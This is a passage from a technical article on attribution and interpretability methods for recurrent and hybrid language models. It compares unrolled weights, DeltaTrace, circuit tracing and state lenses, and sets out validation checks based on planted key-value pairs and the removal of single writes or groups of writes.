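Earlier layers mix tokens over much longer distances. Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, measured this in models that answer questions about videos. They ran a model on all image tokens and picked the most important ones at a given layer. They then reran it with only those tokens from the first layer onward, and compared the tokens' vectors at that layer between the two runs. In one setting with 256 frames, the vectors differed by 45.2 degrees in a Mamba–Transformer hybrid and 22.2 degrees in a Transformer.

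They conclude that the remaining tokens in the hybrid had absorbed information from the discarded ones. The experiment compares two different models, and an angle doesn't directly measure the amount of information. But the result shows that the vector at one position can depend heavily on the tokens at other positions. The 22-degree angle in the Transformer also shows that this problem isn't limited to recurrent layers.

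### Keys and gates depend on the text

Unrolling holds the keys, queries, gates and write strengths fixed, although the model computes all of them from the text. Changing one early word can change what every later layer writes and how long that information stays in the state. An unrolled sum doesn't count these effects as contributions of that word.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing a run on the original text with one in which some tokens are masked. The values, keys, queries and gates all differ between the two runs, so dividing the total change among them requires a convention.

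For example, suppose a weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2, so their product rises by 1.3. Changing only the value would add 0.5, and changing only the weight would add 0.4. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both change. Liang and colleagues split such terms equally, which attributes 0.7 of the rise to the value and 0.6 to the weight. For a full Gated DeltaNet sequence, they derive two exact ways of dividing the change and average them. Splitting equally is reasonable, but other splits would also add up to the total change.

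The exact weight can also be a poor guide to which tokens a model needs. In their video study, Jiang and colleagues ranked image tokens by their unrolled Mamba weights and kept about a quarter of them. Average accuracy fell by up to 8.1 points, depending on the layers used for the ranking. Ranking by the match between query and key alone, without the decay, worked better.

The unrolled weights correctly describe how little an old token adds to one layer's readout after many steps of decay. But dropping the token removes it from all later layers, including attention layers that could still have read it.

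### Removing and transplanting in a whole model

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, show how much the result can depend on the kind of intervention. They gave Qwen3.5-9B lists of eight key-value pairs, each followed by a question about one key. The model's recurrent layers come in blocks of three, with an attention layer after each block. They either zeroed a block's recurrent output at every position or replaced its output at the final position with the output from a prompt asking about another key.

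| Block | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by the transplant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First block | 1% | 0% |
| Block just before the attention layer that finds the answer | 100% | 99% |

The first block is essential according to the removal test and the later one seems unnecessary, but the transplant suggests the opposite. The first block preserves the identity of each token, which the lookup needs for any question. The later block determines which entry the attention layer looks up, but other layers can compensate if it is removed.

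Accuracy understates the damage. Removing the later block halved the model's preference for the right answer over an alternative and reduced the attention on the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but two later attention layers recovered the answer. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing the corresponding block lowered accuracy to 13%.

The experiment also shows that a recurrent readout can matter without containing the answer. At the final position, the later block supplies the query and attention fetches the value. In such a layer, the unrolled weights may be large for the key named in the question and small for the list entry that contains the answer. The weights could then describe the readout correctly without showing where the answer came from.

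### Which contributions are well defined

Each of these quantities has a definite meaning once we specify what stays fixed and which output we are explaining. In the table, removing a write leaves its forget gate in place.

| Quantity | What stays fixed | Do the parts add up? | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrolled weight times value | all keys, queries, gates and write strengths | yes, to the readout | How much of each written value is in this readout? |
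| Match times stored correction | the same | yes, to the readout | Which write put this content into the state? |
| Contribution to a candidate's score | the same, plus the candidate's vector | yes, to the score | Which written values support this answer? |
| Removal effect of one write | everything the layer computes from other tokens except the state | only in additive states | How would this readout differ without the write? |
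| Effect of masking a word | the other words and the trained weights | not in general | How would the model's output differ without this word? |
| Effect of a transplant | the rest of the receiving run | not in general | Is this content enough to change the answer? |

The first four rows concern vectors written at particular positions in one layer. Only masking directly tests the influence of a word in the text, and its result depends on what replaces the word. The state does not determine any of these quantities without a record of the run.

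## Choosing and checking an attribution method for recurrent layers

An attribution method scores each earlier token's contribution to an output. Every such method holds some quantities fixed while it traces the output back, so it gives no score to influence that passes through them. For recurrent layers, the main choice is whether to hold the keys, queries and gates fixed.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What a score means |
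| --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit attention map | keys, queries, gates and write strengths | coefficient of a written value in one layer's readout, often averaged over channels |
| Relevance propagation | depends on the rule for each operation | share of the output score under those rules |
| DeltaTrace | the response to explain | share of the change in that response's log probability after masking all the chosen tokens |
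| Attribution graph from a replacement model | attention patterns and normalisation factors, and in a recurrent layer also keys, queries and gates | direct effect of one internal feature on another |
| Removal and rerun | the trained weights and the rest of the text | measured effect of that removal |

### Early methods for Mamba

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) unrolls Mamba's recurrence into a matrix of weights and uses it like an attention map. The difficulty is that every channel has its own map, which is itself a sum of one map per state entry. A small Mamba vision model has 384 channels, where a comparable Transformer has three attention heads. Counting the 16 state entries per channel separately, the Mamba model has about 2,000 times as many maps per layer.

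To combine a model's maps into one, Ali and colleagues average each layer's maps over its channels, add the identity matrix for the part of each vector that bypasses the layer, and multiply the results across layers. Averaging can hide a token's influence. If a token has a weight of 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another, its average is zero even though it affects both. The product also ignores the length of each written value. When Wolf and colleagues compared such maps with those of Transformers, they took absolute values and rescaled them, which also removes the signs.

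*MambaLRP* (2024) propagates the output's score backward through the layers in a single pass. It requires conservation, which means that the total score stays the same from layer to layer, but many ways of dividing the score meet this requirement. For example, if a gate of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, a rule could assign the whole result of 2 to the value, or 1 to the value and 1 to the gate.

A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers with 1,024 channels each, so one text produces 49,152 maps. *LaTIM* (2025) reduces this number by rearranging the layer's calculation to get one total contribution from each input token to each output, as earlier methods had done for Transformers.

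Inspecting a single layer with an implicit attention map still takes little compute. But these three methods were designed for Mamba, which has no delta rule, so their design did not have to account for writes that also erase old content.

### How DeltaTrace divides a change

DeltaTrace, the October 2026 method of Liang and colleagues, covers both attention and Gated DeltaNet layers and lets their keys, queries and gates change. It works in five steps:

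1. Choose a response the model has already written and the prompt tokens to explain. The response's score F is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the response so far.
2. Compute F twice, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-sequence marker in place of every chosen token. The difference, ΔF, is the amount to divide among the tokens.
3. For every operation in the model, use the values from both runs to calculate how much its output changed per unit of change in its input.
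4. Start with a slope of 1 at F and carry these slopes backward through the model to the input.
5. For each chosen token, multiply its slopes by the difference between its own input vector and the marker's, and add up the products.

The slopes are those of secants, lines through two points on a curve, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the slope of the tangent at one point. Suppose an operation squares its input, and the input is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original. The output rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The secant has a slope of 4, which multiplied by the input change of 2 gives 8, while the tangent at 3 has a slope of 6 and would give 12. Because the secant slopes reproduce each operation's change exactly, the token scores add up to ΔF.

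A positive score means that the token supported the response, and a negative score means that the token counted against it. Adding the scores of individual tokens gives the score of a sentence or passage.

### Going backward through the memory

In a Gated DeltaNet layer, an early token can affect a much later readout through every update in between. At each token, the layer applies the forget gate to its state, writes a delta-rule correction and reads the result with the query. DeltaTrace starts from the slopes of all the readouts and works backward from the last token to the first. At each token, it passes the readout's slopes to the query and the state. It adds the state's slopes to those arriving from later tokens, then passes the sum through the update to the value, the key, the two gates and the previous state. The slopes for keys and gates continue into earlier layers, so a word can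 get a score for changing what the model writes or forgets.

The forget gate and the old state may both differ between the runs. If they are α and S in the original run and α′ and S′ in the masked one, there are two exact ways to divide the change in their product:

$$\alpha S - \alpha' S' = \alpha\,(S - S') + S'\,(\alpha - \alpha') = \alpha'\,(S - S') + S\,(\alpha - \alpha')$$

This choice matters even when the state is a single number. Suppose the old state is 1 in the masked run and 2 in the original, while the forget gate is 1 in the masked run and 0.5 in the original. Their product is 1 in both runs, but the first formula gives the state a contribution of 0.5 and the gate −0.5, while the second gives them 1 and −1. DeltaTrace averages the two results over the layer's whole memory calculation, which in this example gives 0.75 and −0.75.

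The calculation needs two forward runs and one backward pass, however many tokens it scores. Measuring the effect of removing each token separately would take one run per token. The calculation processes the recurrence in chunks of 64 tokens and saves the states between them, so its extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### What a correct total doesn't prove

Checking that the scores add up to ΔF is a good test of the code, but it is only weak evidence that the individual scores are right. Giving each of 1,000 tokens a score of ΔF/1,000 would also pass. In the one-number example, all three divisions add up to the correct total of zero, although their contributions differ by a factor of two.

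ΔF measures the effect of masking all the chosen tokens together, so a token's share of ΔF may differ from the effect of masking it alone. If a fact is stated twice, for example, dividing ΔF equally gives each statement half the effect, even though masking only one may change nothing.

The total also depends on the replacement. A prompt full of end-of-sequence markers is unlike ordinary text, and neutral words in the same places could give a different ΔF. Both runs score the same stored response, even if the model would have written something else after seeing the masked prompt. DeltaTrace therefore explains why this response became more or less probable, but a separate test is needed to find out how the model would have answered the masked prompt.

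### Deletion tests and results

Liang and colleagues evaluate the scores with a deletion test. They mask the tokens in 20 steps, from the highest score to the lowest, and recompute the probability of the response after each step. They then scale the resulting curve to start at 1 with the full prompt and end at 0 with everything masked.

RISE is the area under this curve, and lower is better. The area is 0.025 if the first step removes everything the response depends on, and 0.5 if the curve falls in a straight line.

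Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also checks the sizes of the scores. After each step, it takes the difference between the height of the curve and the share of the positive scores that belongs to tokens still in the prompt. It adds this difference to the height, rescales the result and takes the area. A method therefore does badly if it ranks the tokens correctly but gives most of the total to one of them when the response depends on several.

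The evaluation on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention layers, has 1,243 examples in 13 tasks. It compares DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, an earlier method from 2026 that repeatedly traces the sources of a response. The table shows six of the tasks, with FlashTrace's result first in each cell:

| Task | Evidence found | RISE | MAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| retrieve 2 keys | 53% / 72% | 0.098 / 0.100 | 0.255 / 0.131 |
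| retrieve 8 keys | 11% / 15% | 0.370 / 0.403 | 0.439 / 0.589 |
| retrieve 2 values of one key | 61% / 84% | 0.097 / 0.080 | 0.247 / 0.108 |
| follow a variable through 10 assignments | 82% / 94% | 0.154 / 0.156 | 0.231 / 0.204 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 58% / 96% | 0.215 / 0.147 | 0.313 / 0.237 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | – | 0.378 / 0.264 | 0.484 / 0.337 |

"Evidence found" is the share of the known evidence that falls among the highest-ranked 10% of tokens, or 30% for the variable task. For HotpotQA, it is the share of questions for which every supporting fact is among the sentences selected within a 30% limit. DeltaTrace finds more evidence in all 11 tasks with this measure. It has a lower RISE in 9 of the 13 tasks and a lower MAS in 12.

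Evidence recovery and deletion measures give conflicting results when the model has to retrieve several different keys. With eight keys, DeltaTrace finds more of the evidence but does worse on both deletion measures. This can happen because the evidence labels mark the sentences that contain the answers, while the deletion test measures which tokens the particular response depends on under masking.

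The deletion test also favours DeltaTrace to some extent, because it masks tokens with the same marker that DeltaTrace uses for its reference run. A test with a different replacement would be more independent. Since Qwen3.5-9B has attention layers, good results for the whole model don't show that DeltaTrace divides attribution correctly inside the recurrent layers. Showing that would take a test that uses a purely recurrent model or removes individual writes.

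### What circuit tracing would need

The methods so far score tokens. Circuit tracing instead tries to show the intermediate steps of a calculation. It replaces each of a Transformer's MLPs, the layers that process every token separately, with a transcoder. A transcoder is a second network trained to give the same output through a few active features, most of which stand for a recognisable concept. An attribution graph then connects the input tokens, the features and the output.

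Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, drew such graphs for Qwen-3 Transformers. For the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", the graph shows a feature for "accountant" that makes the article "an" more likely before the model has written either word. The strength of each connection is exact as long as the attention patterns and normalisation factors are held fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes the same quantities and each feature's on-or-off state, and deletes connections below a small threshold.

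In a recurrent layer, the same approach would freeze the keys, queries, forget gates and write strengths. The readout is then a sum of values with fixed weights, and the strength of a connection through the layer is its unrolled weight times the part of the value that comes from the feature. The approach would also have to freeze the output gate and the activation function after the short convolution. Another problem is that blocks in the first Mamba have no separate MLP for a transcoder to replace.

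Such a graph would miss any word that acts through a frozen quantity. If "the meeting is on Tuesday" is followed by "correction: Friday", the word "correction" might raise the write strength for "Friday" and so erase "Tuesday". The graph would show a strong connection from "Friday" and a weak one from "Tuesday", but none from "correction", which caused the difference. In gate-patching experiments by Yarden and colleagues, changing only the step sizes at ten digits decided whether Mamba-2 recalled a phone number, which suggests that such effects can be large.

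Hybrid models add a second gap. In the models of Zeng and colleagues, a recurrent block supplies the query for a later attention layer's lookup, and transplanting the block's recurrent state redirects that lookup. An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns could trace the value "wood" from the dictionary to the answer, but it would not show why the model looked up "mango" instead of "cherry".

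To include these effects, a graph could treat every key, query and gate as a separate target and trace what produced it. It would then need many more nodes and, like DeltaTrace, a rule for dividing the credit for a product among its factors.

### Many small connections

The graph would also contain many weak connections. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the recurrent heads of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 have about 480 million unrolled weights. Full attention has as many weights per head, but softmax can push most of them close to zero. In a recurrent head that forgets little, poorly matching keys leave small positive and negative weights throughout the text.

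In the earlier example of 500 pairs in a 128-by-128 state, deleting all weights between −0.2 and 0.2 keeps the right pair and about 12 others but removes about two thirds of the total squared weight. The remaining weights can still explain a correct choice, because the right pair contributes nearly all of the right answer's score, but they can't reproduce the readout that the next layer receives. They also can't explain a wrong answer that scores highest because of hundreds of small overlaps, since the deletion removes those overlaps.

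Limiting the number of features causes a similar loss. Hanna and Ameisen allow up to 7,500 features per graph. For a 1,000-token text, that is an average of 7.5 per token across all layers, so a graph of a long list would have to leave out most of what the layers wrote.

No attribution graph with features seems to exist yet for a recurrent or hybrid language model, at least among preprints. Zeng and colleagues come closest for hybrids, but they use removal and transplants instead of a replacement model. When they swapped the recurrent layers in the first block of Qwen3.5-9B for a linear map that treats each token separately, the model still answered every dictionary question correctly, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. Matching the original model on one task therefore doesn't show that a replacement works in the same way.

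### Reading the state as a table

Another approach is to examine what the state contains without determining which token wrote it. Koren and colleagues turn the state into a table with one row for every possible key and one column for every possible value. To build the table, they multiply the state on one side by the queries that every token in the vocabulary would produce, and on the other by the vectors that turn a readout into scores for output tokens.

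For a simplified Mamba layer trained on MQAR, the state itself looks like random numbers, but the table closely matches the list of pairs in the text. The method uses the trained model's own projections, so there is no additional decoder that could have learned the answers. The method suits a single layer whose queries depend only on the current token. In deeper layers, a token's query also depends on the text before it, so the table has no single row for that token.

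Large tables also contain many false entries. Suppose a 64-by-64 state holds 100 random pairs drawn from 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values. A lookup with a known key succeeds about 99% of the time. But the full table has nearly 17 million cells, each with crosstalk that has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A cut-off of 0.5, halfway between the expected scores of absent and stored pairs, keeps almost all the true pairs but also more than 10,000 false ones. Raising it to 0.8 leaves only a handful of false pairs but loses about ten true ones. The table is therefore better for checking suspected pairs than for discovering unknown ones.

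### A lens for the recurrent state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, developed a lens for reading words from the states of large pretrained Mamba models. They measure how a small change in each number of the state would change the vector the model predicts from, at the current and later tokens, and average these effects over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Multiplying a state by these averages gives a prediction vector, which the model's own output layer uses to rank the vocabulary.

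The lens can reveal words that the model has inferred. One prompt is a question about the northern border of the state where the Space Needle stands. In one layer of Mamba-2, the lens ranks "Seattle" first from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. Because the prompt never contains "Seattle", the lens output doesn't identify which tokens it came from. The source is probably "Space Needle", but showing this would take an experiment that changes those words.

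Wang and Reid tested how much earlier content remains readable by giving the models lists of 80 words. They counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five in at least one of 63 layers, and averaged the counts over the last quarter of the list. The averages were 7.5 words for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2. A second method, which describes each state as a combination of up to 25 word directions, gave 18.7 and 18.6.

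Neither number is the capacity of the state. The counts differ by more than a factor of two between methods, and they change even more with the number of layers used. With only some of Mamba-1's layers, the first method found 0.3 words instead of 7.5. The lens also detects words that the model is ready to output, so it can miss information in another form. In one prompt about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never reaches the lens's top 100, yet Mamba-2 correctly answers with the number 5.

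Words that the lens reads from a model may not affect its answer. Wang and Reid edited the states and the vectors passed between layers along the lens's directions, for example to replace Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language. In Mamba-2, swapping the two concepts produced the correct answer for the new concept in 7 of 90 trials. A stronger edit put the new concept among the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials of a simpler task, where the model only had to name the concept. On two-step questions, the stronger edit often made the models output the inserted word itself instead of the answer that follows from it.

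### First check: planted pairs

Attribution scores need to be tested on a task where the correct source is known. The simplest is to give the model a list of random key-value pairs and ask for the value of one key. The model can't guess a random value from general knowledge, so the pair with that key should get the highest score.

The list should include a decoy that has the same value under a different key:

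```
mango = wood, cherry = steel, ginger = wood, ...
What is the value of mango?
```

Without the decoy, a method could succeed by marking the word that matches the answer, regardless of how the model uses that word. A second version of the prompt should use "ginger" as the query. The answer is still "wood", but the highest score should move to the other pair.

Scores within a short range of positions around each pair should count toward that pair, since the convolution may shift its content to the next token. In a hybrid model, the recurrent layer's scores may correctly point to the key in the question while the attention layer's scores correctly point to the pair in the list, so the test has to specify which layer and output it examines.

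Another useful check is to assign a new value to one of the keys later in the list. Under the delta rule, a method should give the later pair a high score if the state has replaced the old value. If the model answers with the old value, the earlier pair should get the high score. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so smaller differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

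### Second check: removing single writes

The next check compares each write's score with the measured effect of removing that write. For one layer with fixed keys and gates, this effect can be calculated exactly. If the calculated effect differs from the one measured by rerunning the layer without the write, the implementation has a bug or removes something else, such as the forget gate. Measuring the effect on the whole model's output also requires rerunning the later layers.

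Setting a write to zero can put the model into a condition that never occurs in ordinary use. A safer test replaces the write with the corresponding one from a matched text. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, by Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, relies mainly on such replacements. In one example, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to an office, and the text stops just before naming the person who gets a necklace from Lauren and Isaac. The correct next word is "Lucas", and the matched text changes one name so that a different answer is correct.

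The model has 370 million parameters and 48 layers, and predicts correctly about 96% of the time. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the input of one layer at one position with the input from the matched sentence. Replacements in layers 0 and 39 changed the prediction most. Replacing the recurrent state at single positions confirmed that layer 39 uses each name from the following position.

The most direct test changed which name the layer stores. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the recurrence's inputs for each name over 50 to 100 sentences. In new sentences, they subtracted the average for the current name and added the average for another. This made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. The averages worked equally well in any of the first three name positions, but much less well when swapped with averages for names that appear a second time.

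This is strong evidence that the content at those positions determines the answer. The study also plots how similar each token's write is to later states, and these plots first drew attention to the shift by one position. The study warns against relying on them, because similarity alone doesn't show that the model uses the written content. An implicit attention map needs the same caution until a replacement test confirms it.

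### Third check: removing groups

Removing one component at a time can miss important content if the model has a backup for it. In the study of Mamba, about half the layers could be removed one after another with little loss of accuracy, provided the least important remaining layer was removed each time. Those layers may still contribute to the intact model.

A group test should therefore remove every copy of a fact, or all the writes at one position in several layers. If removing two writes together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, each can compensate for the loss of the other. If the joint effect is smaller than that sum, they probably act through the same path. There are too many groups to test them all, but the scores can help narrow the choice.

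The result should be compared with results for random groups containing the same number of writes. In a layer with forget gates, the random writes should also be of similar age, since recent writes usually have more influence than old ones. Hanna and Ameisen used a similar control for their features. Setting random features to zero sometimes made the model worse, but amplifying them never helped. Amplifying the features they were studying greatly improved the model's choice of "an".

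One can also start with every path blocked and restore them one at a time. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso gave every convolution inputs from the matched sentence, so that no layer could move the needed information between tokens. They then restored whichever layer helped most and repeated this until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them. Since removing layer 0 alone does great damage, the layer probably processes each name in place and rarely needs to move it to another token.

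They also used the model's gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between layers, separately for each position. The graph selected from these estimates included some connections from layer 39 to positions before the last. Removing all of these lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%, so an automatically selected graph can contain connections that contribute little to performance on the task.

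### Fourth check: more pairs in the same state

A method that works for eight pairs may fail for 800, so the last check repeats the others with longer lists. Padding the shorter lists keeps the text length constant, which separates the effect of load from that of forgetting. The range from M/32 to M/16 pairs (512 to 1,024 for one 128-by-128 head) is the most informative, because the recall law predicts that errors become common there.

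A map of unrolled weights can look just as convincing when the model has started to fail. At 985 pairs, where the plain-sum estimate gets half the answers wrong, the right pair still has by far the largest weight, so the map would highlight that pair even when the model answers with a different value.

Evaluations should therefore report results separately for right and wrong answers, and for wrong answers they should compute the scores for the word the model chose. If that word belongs to a stored pair with a similar key, removing that pair's write should usually change the answer. If the word comes from many small overlaps, removing the few highest-ranked writes will often leave the answer unchanged, and the number of writes that must be removed to change it shows how widely the cause is spread.
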